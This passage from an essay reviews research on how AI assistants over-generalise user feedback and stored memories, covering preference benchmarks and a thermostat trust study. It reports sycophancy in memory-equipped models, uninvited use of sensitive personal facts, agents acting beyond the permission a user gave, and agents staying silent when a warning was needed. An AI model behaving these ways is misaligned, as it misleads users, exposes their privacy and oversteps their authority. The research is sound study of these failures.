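The user can also mark which parts of an example are essential and which are incidental. In *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples*, Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues apply this to regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. In their illustration, a user wants a pattern that accepts phone numbers with an optional plus sign at the front. She gives some examples that should match and some that shouldn't, then marks the plus sign as literal and the numbers after it as general, meaning any digits will do. When the software proposes a pattern, she can also mark parts of it as desired or undesired.

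Marks like these would help with recorded skills, where a model often has to decide from one recording which details to keep. If the person who recorded the restaurant booking had marked "Scranton" as general, the skill would have been less likely to search for fallback restaurants in Scranton when someone asked for a table in Boston.

"General" is easy to interpret for a digit, because the other digits are the obvious alternatives, but harder for the name of a taxi company. If the user marks the name as general, she might mean any taxi company or any business that sends receipts, so the agent must again choose between two of the original readings.

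### What the user leaves unmarked

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), the user compares examples and describes, in language, the features behind her preference. The learner treats this feedback as teaching, so it assumes that she mentions the features that matter and that those she omits are probably irrelevant. It can then create more training examples by swapping the irrelevant features.

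In the flight example, the user chose a direct morning flight over an indirect afternoon one because, she says, it was direct. The learner infers that the time of day doesn't matter and swaps the two departure times. This adds a comparison that her bookings never provided, in which she prefers a direct afternoon flight to an indirect morning one. The study concludes that feature-level preferences help a learner recover accurate rewards from fewer examples. It also acknowledges that swapping features may be hard in ordinary text, where there is no simple way to change, say, how toxic a reply is without changing anything else.

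The weak point is the assumption that a feature matters less to the user if she doesn't mention it. She may have left out the departure time because it seemed too obvious to mention, or because "direct" was enough of an answer. In that case, the added comparison is false evidence that she would give up a morning departure. Whether the assumption holds probably depends on how many features there are. It may hold for two features on a booking page, but there is some evidence that it doesn't for a long piece of text.

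### Highlighting passages in an answer

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four people to read pairs of long answers that a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had written from source documents such as restaurant reviews and news articles. The annotators highlighted passages, or spans, that they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. They also chose the better answer in each pair, which is the usual way to collect preferences for training.

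The 277 answers in the resulting dataset contain 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones, or about nine dislikes for every like. The illustrative model of marking above does not fit this pattern. It gives a strongly disliked feature a large negative weight, which makes that feature the least likely to be marked, but people seem keener to point out what is wrong. An agent that used the formula would need a separate version for dislikes.

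CH-Wang and colleagues turned the marks into training data by giving each answer back to the model that wrote it, along with the highlights and reasons. The model rewrote one disliked span at a time, from left to right, and could adjust the surrounding text to fit. Each rewrite produced a new version of the answer, and training taught the model to prefer each version to the one before it.

When an annotator prefers one whole answer to another, the two may differ in hundreds of ways, and the preference doesn't show which differences mattered. Two successive versions of the same answer usually differ in one repaired passage and are otherwise mostly the same, as in the comparison with swapped departure times.

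Highlighting increased the average time annotators needed per pair of answers by only 9%, from 419 seconds for a plain comparison to 455 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that most of the work was reading both answers closely, which annotators had to do in either case.

Human judges then compared answers from the trained models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The model trained on the stepwise rewrites scored 1634 and the one trained on plain comparisons scored 1465. On the usual Elo scale, that 169-point gap means the first model's answer would win about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, equivalent to win rates of about 51% to 81%, so the advantage is probably real but could be very small.

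The highlighting method produced 1,303 training pairs and the plain comparisons only 277, but this difference explains little of the gap in scores. When CH-Wang and colleagues cut the highlighting method's stepwise pairs to 277, the score was still 1620. They did not test letting the model choose which passages to repair, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from people's marks and how much from the rewriting.

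Annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better, but hardly at all about which spans to mark or why. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the annotators held opposing views. Nobody had told them to mark every fault, so one annotator might well have agreed with a mark she hadn't made herself. This reading is sensible, and it implies that an agent can't assume the user approves of a passage she left unmarked. She may have liked it, not cared about it, or decided she had already marked enough faults.

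The study also trained one general model on everybody's marks, so it is only indirect evidence about an agent that adapts to one user. A personal agent needs to learn how its user differs from other people, but it may have only a handful of marks to learn from. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the person who asked the question could mark the answer, which would give richer feedback than a thumbs up or down. They leave that for future work, and don't know whether their method would improve models much larger than the one they used.

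The rewriting model's instructions limit each reason to the highlighted passage. Training then removes this limit, because it changes how the trained model writes every later answer. With four annotators and four kinds of document, some of the odder highlights may cancel out, but a single user's complaint about a wordy sentence in a contract summary might make the agent's birthday messages curt.

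### Why she marked it, and how widely it applies

Suppose that a user strikes out "I hope this email finds you well" in a draft to her sister. She may find it too formal for family but fine for clients. She may consider it a cliché and want it gone from every email. Or the email may be about their mother's illness, and the line is wrong only there. The highlight covers the same seven words in each case. The reasons that CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators tick would help the agent distinguish these cases, since "the tone or style doesn't fit" leads to a different lesson from "it doesn't add anything useful". But the agent still couldn't determine from either reason which emails the lesson applies to.

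Zhang, Zhang and Xing, who studied software that picks out articles for a reader, describe what a mark on a relevant feature can mean. A feature is *sufficient* if everything that has it is relevant, and *necessary* if everything relevant has it. For a researcher who works on HIV, the subject heading "AIDS" is probably sufficient. For someone who wants news only in Spanish, "Spanish" is necessary but far from sufficient, because she doesn't want every article in Spanish. Both readers might mark their feature as important, and an agent that confused the two cases would send the second reader far too many articles.

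They measure a feature's sufficiency as the probability that an item with the feature is relevant, and its necessity as the probability that a relevant item has the feature. The table shows both measures for a mark on the word "taxi" in the earlier example of 200 receipts, where 40 are from taxi companies and 10 of those 40 are from one company, with the added assumption that there are also 20 train receipts.

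| What the user means to file | Sufficiency of "taxi" | Necessity of "taxi" |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts from that company | 10/40 = 0.25 | 10/10 = 1 |
| All taxi receipts | 40/40 = 1 | 40/40 = 1 |
| All taxi and train receipts | 40/40 = 1 | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| All receipts | 40/40 = 1 | 40/200 = 0.20 |

A mark on "taxi" fits the second row best, but someone who means the third might naturally highlight the same word. If she could add that "taxi" is sufficient but not necessary, the agent would at least know to look for other kinds of receipt that belong in the folder.

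Zhang, Zhang and Xing saw no significant difference between a version of their system that asked users to pick out relevant features and one that asked which features were sufficient and which were necessary. Feedback on features did improve the selection of articles, especially when the software had few or no examples to start from. The researchers treated users' answers as uncertain, because users usually don't know enough to be exact about such things. So a more precise question may not get a more precise answer, at least when users have to answer it in the abstract.

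A marked word can also mean different things in different places. *An Interactive Tool for Natural Language Processing on Clinical Text* (Trivedi, Hwa and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool for people who review colonoscopy reports. The user highlights a phrase that supports a classification and can apply it to every report containing that phrase. The researchers warn that this works only if the phrase has a consistent meaning across the reports. The tool can display every sentence in the collection that contains a word such as "biopsy", branching into the different phrases around it, so the user can check what else her feedback would affect. A mail agent could do the same for "taxi", and its user might notice a hotel confirmation that only gives directions to the taxi rank.

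A mark on one feature may miss how that feature combines with others. In *Explainable Active Learning for Preference Elicitation*, Cantürk and Aydoğan (2023) had people sort the attributes of recipes into those that counted for the recipe, counted against it or made no difference. The system applied these judgments to food in general. Cantürk and Aydoğan point out that someone may like pizza and like pineapple but dislike pineapple on pizza. If she marks "pineapple" as the problem with a pizza, an agent that stores "dislikes pineapple" will also avoid suggesting fruit salad with pineapple. The paper suggests letting people give reasons that apply to one item only, and notes that the system would then have to adjust that part of its model without damaging the rest.

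A mark also doesn't show how strongly a user feels. Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020), in *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like*, ask for a score as well as the marks. In their example, someone gives an advertisement for a French restaurant 4.5 and indicates that she likes French things but dislikes food advertisements. The marks determine which features the learner considers, and scores for many items let it estimate each feature's weight. In their simulations only about 20 of 200 features mattered, so the marks spared the learner from fitting many useless weights. But the simulated users always knew which features affected their preferences, and real users may not.

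People often supply some of the missing information if they have the chance. In *Beyond Feature Relevance*, Gajos asked users to choose between pairs of digital cameras and explain their choices in their own words. Some just named a feature, such as disliking AA batteries. Others gave a combination of features ("I love Nikon SLRs"), a threshold (a resolution below what they wanted), a general preference for one thing over another, or a hypothetical, such as choosing the Pentax if it had cost the same. Some described a trade-off, such as giving up AA batteries to save $250.

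Gajos then added each kind of explanation to the training data as an artificial example. Combinations, thresholds, general preferences and hypotheticals each improved predictions modestly but consistently, and by more than marking relevant features did. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because this was a preliminary study of a single shopping task and Gajos considered artificial examples a relatively ineffective way to use such feedback. But it makes sense that these explanations helped more than highlights, since they include conditions and amounts that a highlight leaves out. If the flight user marks "direct" and adds "unless it costs over £100 more", the agent has her preference and a rough measure of what it is worth to her. It would still have to ask whether she would pay that much extra for each member of her family.

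## How often do assistants apply a learned preference where it does not belong?

The flight user told her agent where her preference stops by adding "unless it costs over £100 more". The agent has less to infer, but it still has to respect the limit. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found in *RLVF* that language models often fail to respect such limits. When a model's prompt included feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", the model also changed answers that the feedback did not cover.

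The researchers wrote half of the 100 pieces of feedback, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Each piece applied only in some contexts. One asked for code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions. It applies to a request to write a queue in Python, but not to a completely unrelated question about when the Haitian revolution began. The hardest prompts look related but are out of scope, such as a question about good C++ libraries for trees.

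Stephan and colleagues compared each adapted model with the original using two scores. The adherence score measures how much better the adapted model follows the feedback on prompts within the feedback's scope, where 1 means much better and 0 means no change. The second score measures how much the model's behaviour shifts, in either direction, on prompts outside that scope, so lower is better.

| Method | Adherence inside the scope | Change outside the scope |
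|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, and the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on answers revised to follow the feedback | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to out-of-scope prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Training to prefer revised answers to the originals | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The first row is closest to user memory, which also puts sentences about the user in the prompt. The model had instructions to apply the feedback only where relevant, but the change outside the feedback's scope was still about three-quarters as large as the improvement inside it.

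### Training on both sides of the boundary

C3PO, the method Stephan and colleagues propose, trains the model on examples of where the feedback applies and where it doesn't. GPT-4 reads the feedback and writes prompts inside its scope, along with prompts that only look related. Clearly unrelated prompts come from an existing dataset. The model answers all of them as it normally would, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimises this sum:

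loss = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term falls as the model comes to favour the revised answers over the originals. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, fall as the model becomes more likely to reproduce its original answers to prompts outside the scope. Removing those two terms gives the method in the fifth row of the table, where the change outside the scope is more than three times as large.

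Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO reduced changes to out-of-scope answers by 70%, but it also reduced in-scope adherence by 17%. A stricter constraint, which made the model match its original probabilities at every step of an out-of-scope answer, substantially reduced adherence.

The experiments used Mistral-7B, a small, old model. C3PO also relies on GPT-4 to infer from the user's feedback where it should apply. That is reasonable when the feedback mentions emails to the boss, but if the user says only "no emojis", GPT-4 has to guess, and the training builds that guess into the model. Each piece of feedback also needs its own training run. Stephan and colleagues could add together the changes learned from two pieces of feedback with almost no loss, but they tested only ten pairs, and a long-term user may give hundreds of corrections.

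### Personal facts in unrelated answers

Current assistants mostly keep notes about the user instead of retraining the model. *Over-personalisation* means applying a stored preference or personal fact to answers or actions where it does not belong. In 2026, several groups published benchmarks that measure it.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test items built around 20 users, with histories taken from LoCoMo, an existing set of long, multi-session dialogues. Some questions have nothing to do with the user. For example, someone who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and the answer should not mention food. Others are bait questions that touch on one of the user's interests without being about the user. The benchmark also covers repetition, where the assistant brings the same memories into answer after answer, and *sycophancy*, where it agrees with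 the user at the expense of accuracy.

On unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, where 100 means no unnecessary personalisation. Its score fell to 77.6 when it could retrieve past dialogue and to 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system. Across all three problems, six models and four kinds of memory, adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%.

Repetition makes up a third of the overall figure but is the least convincing of the three measures. Hu and colleagues measure it by the similarity between a model's answers to related questions. A vegetarian who asks for five dinner ideas should get five vegetarian answers, but some of that similarity would count against the assistant. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) allow an assistant to use a preference several times before they expect it to stop. On their chatbot version, current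 models scored between 80.5 and 98.2 out of 100.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for "cross-domain leakage", in which a memory from one area of life inappropriately influences an answer about another. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. Memories of education and formative experiences leaked into health questions most often. On questions where a stored belief might lead the model to agree with the user, the median failure rate was about 97%.

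These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose and counted the cases. They used an automated search to rewrite the memories and questions so that models would fail more often, and kept the versions that did this best. A model also failed a case if any one of its three answers was bad, so a 53% failure rate could mean that anywhere from 18% to 53% of individual answers were bad. *PersistBench* is therefore better evidence of which models are more prone to leakage than of how often a user would see it.

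Bringing up sensitive facts uninvited is worse than misapplying a preference. In *HUSH-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired 2,400 harmless prompts with histories that each contained one marked sensitive disclosure. They scored, from 0 to 100, how far four models worked the sensitive history into their answers uninvited. Without memory, the scores were close to zero. With memory, one model scored between 8.9 and 26.6, depending on the memory setting, and the other three between 51.3 and 83.0. Xu and colleagues assume that an assistant should use such history only when the current message gives it a reason to, a policy they describe as conservative. Some users would want the assistant to use their history more freely.

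### The right topic in the wrong situation

A memory can be on the same topic as a request and still not suit it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. An assistant that matches memories to requests by topic may recommend fast tracks.

Feng and colleagues tested whether models could choose among three ways of handling a preference. The model should ignore a preference that doesn't bear on the request, let it support the answer if general suggestions would also be welcome, and let it dominate if the user wants only results that fit it. The test set has 953 human-checked cases.

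When a preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the models' prompt included a reminder to judge whether each memory applied. When the preference should have dominated, GPT-5 was right 82% of the time. With several preferences in memory, people handled all of them correctly in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 2%.

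*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) isolates the effect of the situation more cleanly, using 1,227 pairs in which the stored preference and the user's request are identical and only the circumstances differ. The preference should guide the answer in one situation but not in the other. Each model responded to every pair both by choosing from four prepared replies and by writing its own.

In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. In the first situation she can afford it, but in the second her wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply from the list both times. When it had to write its own answer to the second situation, it told her to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop.

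The table shows the results as percentages. The columns on choosing count single situations, and those on writing count pairs.

| Model | Chose the preference where it fits | Chose it where it doesn't | Wrote both answers around it | Wrote two suitable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
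| GLM-5.3 | 75.1 | 18.4 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4 | 23.0 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6 | 20.3 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

Most of these models can tell the two situations apart when they are shown the alternatives, but they rarely act on the difference when they write their own answers. Even in pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it used the preference in both written answers between 71.8% and 92.2% of the time. Users normally get written answers, so the last two columns are closer to their experience.

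The scoring of written answers is strict in two ways. It counts implicit reliance on the preference as use, and it leaves out pairs in which a model hedged, as in "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company", although many users would find such an answer helpful. Lu and colleagues excluded between 6% and 18% of the pairs for hedging or invalid output. Even if every excluded pair counted as a success, the best model would succeed on only about 29%.

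Assistants can also keep applying a preference after the situation behind it has ended. Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants stop using a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, once it has expired. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in about 26% of cases when it worked from a running summary of the user's history. With Mem0, a commercial system that retrieves individual facts, the figure was 51%. A retrieved fact such as "is planning a cruise" matches a question about holidays just as well after the cruise as before.

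### What causes it

Hu and colleagues propose that assistants retrieve irrelevant memories, pay them too much attention and apply them indiscriminately. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Several teams compared the same model with and without memories and established that the memories themselves change its answers. When Lu and colleagues removed the memories, GPT-6 Astra's average reliance on the preference in situations where it didn't belong fell from 67.4 to 11.3 on a 100-point scale. Pulipaka and colleagues instead swapped memories at random between test cases, and failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. So the failures come mainly from particular combinations of memory and question, and much less from having memories in the prompt at all.

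Hu and colleagues observed that memory systems returned many entries even for questions unrelated to anything in the user's history. This observation alone doesn't show that the extra entries caused the bad answers, but Pulipaka and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval directly by admitting only memories above a certain similarity to the question. Leakage fell from 50% to zero as they raised the threshold.

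Irrelevant retrieval can't explain the coffee answer, however, because both the preference and the question were about coffee. When Lu and colleagues used a filter to check whether the preference was relevant to the request, it marked the preference as relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. Shrinking the memory from 16 entries to the five most closely related didn't help either, and four of the five models tested chose the preference in the wrong situation slightly more often.

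Language models assign attention weights to the parts of their input as they write. Hu and colleagues found that memories received more than twice as much weight as the question, after adjusting for length. This evidence shows only an association. Heavy weight on memory may cause the bad answers, or it may accompany any answer that uses memory, good or bad. A researcher could test this by reducing the weight on the memories without changing the text and checking whether the answers improve.

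Feng and colleagues found that when a user asked for a gift for a cat, words from an irrelevant preference, such as "reunion" and "lively", became more probable, and the suggestions shifted towards a party. They attribute this to language models' tendency to reuse whatever is in their context. This describes how the preference gets into the answer but doesn't explain why the model fails to keep it out.

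"Applied indiscriminately" describes the problem more than it explains it. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the preference as a requirement and use its reasoning to find ways to satisfy it. The advice to go to another coffee shop fits this idea, but they present the idea as an untested hypothesis. If it is right, more reasoning could make the problem worse. The evidence so far is mixed. In *PersistBench*, the reasoning version of Kimi K2 leaked less than the ordinary version, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 leaked more.

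Feng and colleagues also claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The order of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 fits this claim, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the weakest of the four models, did worst. Four models from different companies are also too few to establish a trend.

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of sensitive facts by giving two models a summary of the user plus 40 of the user's sensitive posts. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for restraint fell by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5. Adding 40 ordinary posts changed each score by less than a point, so the sensitive content caused the drops, not just the extra text.

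### What the remedies cost

An assistant that forgets everything would never over-personalise. In *OP-Bench*, models without memory score best, and Hu and colleagues treat those scores as the upper limit for any remedy. But the same models would also forget that a user is vegetarian, so a useful comparison has to count under-generalisation as well.

*PersistBench*, by Pulipaka and colleagues, includes 100 questions that a model can answer properly only by using a memory. At the threshold that eliminated leakage, a memory filter raised failures on these questions from 20% to 97% because it removed almost every memory, useful or not. Having a second language model select the memories reduced leakage from 50% to 31% and raised failures on these questions from 19% to 27%, but it left sycophancy nearly unchanged.

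Filtering out one sensitive fact may not be enough either. In *HUSH-Bench*, systems that retrieved memories selectively passed the marked sensitive fact to the model in only 23% to 30% of cases. Three of the four models still scored badly, and they still had access to related entries and summaries.

Instructions are easier to try than filters, but their effect is uneven. Lu and colleagues wrote a stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true of the user without applying to the task. With this prompt, Claude Opus 5 chose the preference in the wrong situation 3.6% of the time when picking from prepared replies, down from 11.5%. But seven of the eight models also chose the preference less often where it did fit. When writing its own answers, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations 54% of the time, down from 71%. Its share of pairs with two suitable answers rose from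 17.9% to 26.8%, so nearly three-quarters of pairs still had at least one unsuitable answer.

A more specific prompt can be better than a blanket rule at screening out irrelevant memories while keeping useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary suppressed useful ones too. They then had software write and revise a prompt based on examples of failures. The resulting prompt included instructions to separate directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant memories, and not to treat the user's beliefs as facts. Any other prompt they tried that did better on one kind of error did worse on the other.

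Hu and colleagues tested reminders, self-criticism, worked examples and two ways of condensing the retrieved memories. The methods that raised *OP-Bench* scores the most, by up to 20%, often lowered scores on LoCoMo's questions about the user's history, by up to 8.5%. The methods that preserved recall raised *OP-Bench* scores by at most 6.7%. Recall is only a rough measure of how well an assistant uses preferences where they belong, so these methods could harm personalisation more or less than the LoCoMo scores suggest.

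How a system organises its memory also matters, but no design is reliably safer. In *OP-Bench*, MemU and MEMOS, which summarise memories or record relations between events, over-personalised more than simple retrieval. They also answered more questions about the user's history correctly, but a system can over-personalise more without remembering more. In the same tests with GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 over-personalised more than simple retrieval even though it answered only about 6% of the history questions acceptably, compared with 49% for simple retrieval.

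In *PersonaMem-v3*, replacing the full history with a written summary had opposite effects on two models. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score for restraint rose from 57.0 to 69.9, and it leaked private information in 6.5% of its answers on sensitive matters, down from 36.6%. GPT-5.5's restraint score fell from 75.4 to 71.0. Jiang and colleagues then swapped the two models' summaries. Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's summary, and GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's, so Gemini's improvement did not come from writing safer summaries. The paper reports two different sets of figures for this swap, so only the direction of the effect is dependable.

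Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, works backwards from the way the user phrased her request. It considers several things she might mean and ranks them using a version of Bayes' rule:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The first factor on the right is how likely someone with that intent would be to phrase the request this way. If the user wanted rhythmic music, she would probably not have asked for something to help her sleep. The second factor is how likely this user is to have that intent. A language model can't calculate either probability exactly, so RP-Reasoner has it rank the possible intents on each factor and picks the one with the best combined rank.

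On cases with several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled all of them correctly 24% of the time, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary prompt. It also introduced only a little under-personalisation. Feng and colleagues say that it resolved about 80% of the bad cases from a commercial assistant. But in their own test of those cases, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73%, and an ordinary prompt already did so in 48%. A reminder to check whether memories applied lowered the figure to 13%.

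C3PO still offers one of the better trade-offs, since it removed most of the change outside the feedback's scope and kept most of the adherence inside it. It is hard to compare with later remedies because Stephan and colleagues tested it on explicit feedback with a much older model. Some current models also balance the two well without a special remedy. In *PersistBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 applied memories where they did not belong in 18% of cases and failed on 2% of the useful memories. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 4% and 23%. Which is better depends on whether the user minds intrusive answers more than having to repeat herself.

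### Invented users and model judges

Most of these tests did not use anyone's own preferences. Language models wrote the memories, the questions or both, and people checked some or all of them. This lets researchers change one detail at a time, as *PairPref* does, but it also means that researchers decide when a preference applies. Two people who reviewed 200 pairs from *PairPref* agreed on when a preference applies 99% of the time, although Lu and colleagues had revised the situations first. The high agreement suggests that the cases are clear. Real requests are often less clear, and the user is best placed to decide whether a preference applies to them.

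*PersonaMem-v3* starts from more than a million real social-media interactions. To protect privacy, its underlying dataset pools the histories of people with similar interests, about ten to a pool, and draws artificial users from each pool. GPT-5.5 then invented the artificial users' personalities, messages and chatbot conversations. Feng and colleagues used failures from a deployed commercial assistant, but a collection of failures can't show how often an assistant fails.

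Language models also did most of the grading. Feng and colleagues checked their model judge against two people who scored the severity of errors, and found strong agreement (0.87, where 1 is perfect). Pulipaka and colleagues had six people compare eight models, and the resulting ranking closely matched the judge's. This check supports the order of the models more than the 53% figure, because a judge can rank models correctly and still be too strict or too lenient with all of them. The grades also don't show whether a stray mention of cooking would have annoyed the user, amused her or gone unnoticed.

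### Answers and actions

Most of these benchmarks test what an assistant writes. *OP-Bench* uses single questions, *PairPref* tests replies, and Pulipaka and colleagues leave tool-using agents for future work.

*PersonaMem-v3* tests agents in simulated apps where they can send a message, repost something or decide whether to contact the user at all. Some tests reward the agent for holding back. In one, the user's history contains a recent sensitive event, such as a bereavement, and the agent should not bring it up unprompted. The eight combinations of model and memory scored between 32 and 64 out of 100. In another, the agent has no reason to interrupt the user. GPT-5.5 scored between 43 and 48 on this test, while the Gemini and Claude models scored between 79 and 89.

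Agents can also hold back too much. Jiang and colleagues report that the Claude agents often stayed silent when a message would have been useful, and no model scored above 12.5 at warning users about a likely mistake, such as buying a train ticket to the wrong city for their flight. The tests of sending and reposting also cover other requirements, such as matching the user's voice and addressing the friend's message, so their scores don't measure over-generalisation alone.

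None of these benchmarks measures how often an agent spends money, files a document or changes a booking because of a preference that didn't apply. The design of *PairPref* would suit such a test. A researcher could give the agent the same preference ("prefers direct flights") and the same ticket request each time, vary whether the user is travelling for work or paying for a family of five, and record which flight the agent books. The researcher wouldn't need a model judge to see what the agent did, but someone would still have to decide which flight was right.

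## Does over-generalisation reduce users' trust?

Assistants often apply stored preferences where they don't belong, but this may not reduce users' trust. A user may not notice that her agent has applied a lesson too widely, or may notice and not mind. If her trust does fall, something else about the event may be responsible.

Suppose a user has taught her agent to file taxi receipts under "Travel". She has also let it submit one taxi claim without checking with her. Here are four things the agent might do next:

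| What the agent does | What might lower her trust | Has it over-generalised? |
|---|---|---|
| Files a restaurant receipt under "Travel" | The result is wrong | Yes, it applied the filing rule too widely |
| Files a taxi receipt under the wrong year | The result is wrong | No, it misread the date |
| Files some restaurant receipts under "Travel" and leaves others, for no reason she can see | She can't predict the result | Possibly |
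| Submits a hotel claim, correctly, without checking with her | She didn't want it to act, although the result is correct | Yes, if it took her permission for the taxi claim to cover hotels |

If users' trust depends only on whether results are wrong, misfiling the lunch receipt should reduce it about as much as misreading the date. But over-generalising could reduce trust more, because an agent with too broad a rule will misfile every lunch receipt, and the user may conclude that it has misunderstood her. It could also reduce trust less, because once she has worked out that the agent files all receipts under "Travel", she can predict what it will do and plan around it.

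A fall in trust isn't always bad. To keep her trust well calibrated, this user should trust her agent less with lunches, which it misfiles. It is harmful if she also stops trusting it with taxis, which it files correctly, or if she doesn't notice the errors and keeps trusting it with everything.

### A thermostat that learned from a visit

The most direct evidence comes from *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013), a study of people who owned the Nest, a home thermostat that builds a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people make by hand. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households during 2012, and in ten of the households one person also kept a diary for three weeks. Turning a thermostat down is a demonstration that doesn't show the person's reason, much like dragging a receipt into a folder. At the time, Nest owners had no convenient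 way to mark a change as temporary.

In February 2012, one man said that his thermostat worked well and seemed to understand what temperature he liked. By August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family had turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat then treated the lower setting as a daily habit. He complained that it made assumptions he disliked and that he couldn't train it to stop. He told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

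The thermostat clearly over-generalised here, applying a lesson meant for a visit to ordinary days. It is less clear whether this turned him against the device. The thermostat had also got stuck in its "Away" mode, which is meant for an empty house, and he complained that it never indicated what it was doing. He got wrong results and unpredictable ones, and had no effective way to correct them. The interviews can't show how much each of these problems contributed.

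Nine participants said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight others said the learning did not work well. People who kept adjusting the temperature to suit changing circumstances tended to have more trouble. This pattern is also consistent with one-off changes being the main problem, because a household with a steady routine makes fewer of them. But an irregular household is harder to predict in general, so its thermostat would probably make more mistakes of every kind.

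Some complaints concerned the opposite error, under-generalisation. One participant called the thermostat "arrogant" because it would not keep to a temperature set for the evening. The participant wanted the setting to last for the rest of the night, but the thermostat dropped it too soon. Making the thermostat drop changes faster to address the first man's complaint could have made this problem worse.

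Yang and Newman did not measure trust on a scale, and their participants' behaviour is hard to interpret as simple distrust. Most were satisfied with the Nest overall, largely because it was much easier to use than their old thermostats. Even those who thought it learned poorly generally left the learning switched on, as long as it did not drastically change the schedule they had corrected by hand. The participants may have been unusually patient. They tended to be technically skilled and keen on new technology, and the Nest cost $249 when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men.

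### When users can't tell what went wrong

Users can adjust their trust in response to over-generalisation in particular only if they can recognise it. The thermostat owners often guessed at the cause of a problem, and at least one guessed wrong.

The Nest's Auto-Away feature changed the temperature to save energy when its sensor had detected no movement for about two hours. One participant noticed that the feature was coming on less often than he wanted. In the first weeks he had repeatedly pressed the device to show that someone was at home, and he suspected that he had done this so much that it had over-generalised and learned not to switch to "Away" at all. Months later he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting people.

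Another man deleted the temporary changes that his thermostat had memorised, and it then stopped learning from him. He couldn't work out why and said it was probably his own fault. A user who blames himself may keep trusting a faulty agent. Users may also lose trust in a learning method that was working properly if they wrongly suspect over-generalisation.

Users can also withhold trust before anything has gone wrong. One user complained in his diary that the instructions said very little about how the Nest thermostat learned or decided that people were out, and that he was being asked for trust "perhaps before trust is earned". Without knowing more about how the learning worked, he didn't expect it to do a good job, and he thought it would be easier to set the schedule himself. Maes had hoped that a gradual start would help users understand how an agent makes decisions. The Nest did start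 gradually, taking about a week to produce a schedule, but its owners still struggled to understand its decisions.

Lau (2008), in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, describes similar unease among users of programming-by-demonstration (PBD) software. The paper's lessons come from user studies and informal feedback on three systems. SMARTedit automated repetitive text editing, Sheepdog learned system-administration procedures by watching experts, and CoScripter recorded web tasks as readable scripts.

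Sheepdog stored each procedure as a statistical model that nobody could read, so the only way to find out what a procedure would do was to run it. The administrators it was built for worried because they couldn't rule out that a procedure they had made and sent to a client would wipe the client's hard disk. Lau does not say that this ever happened.

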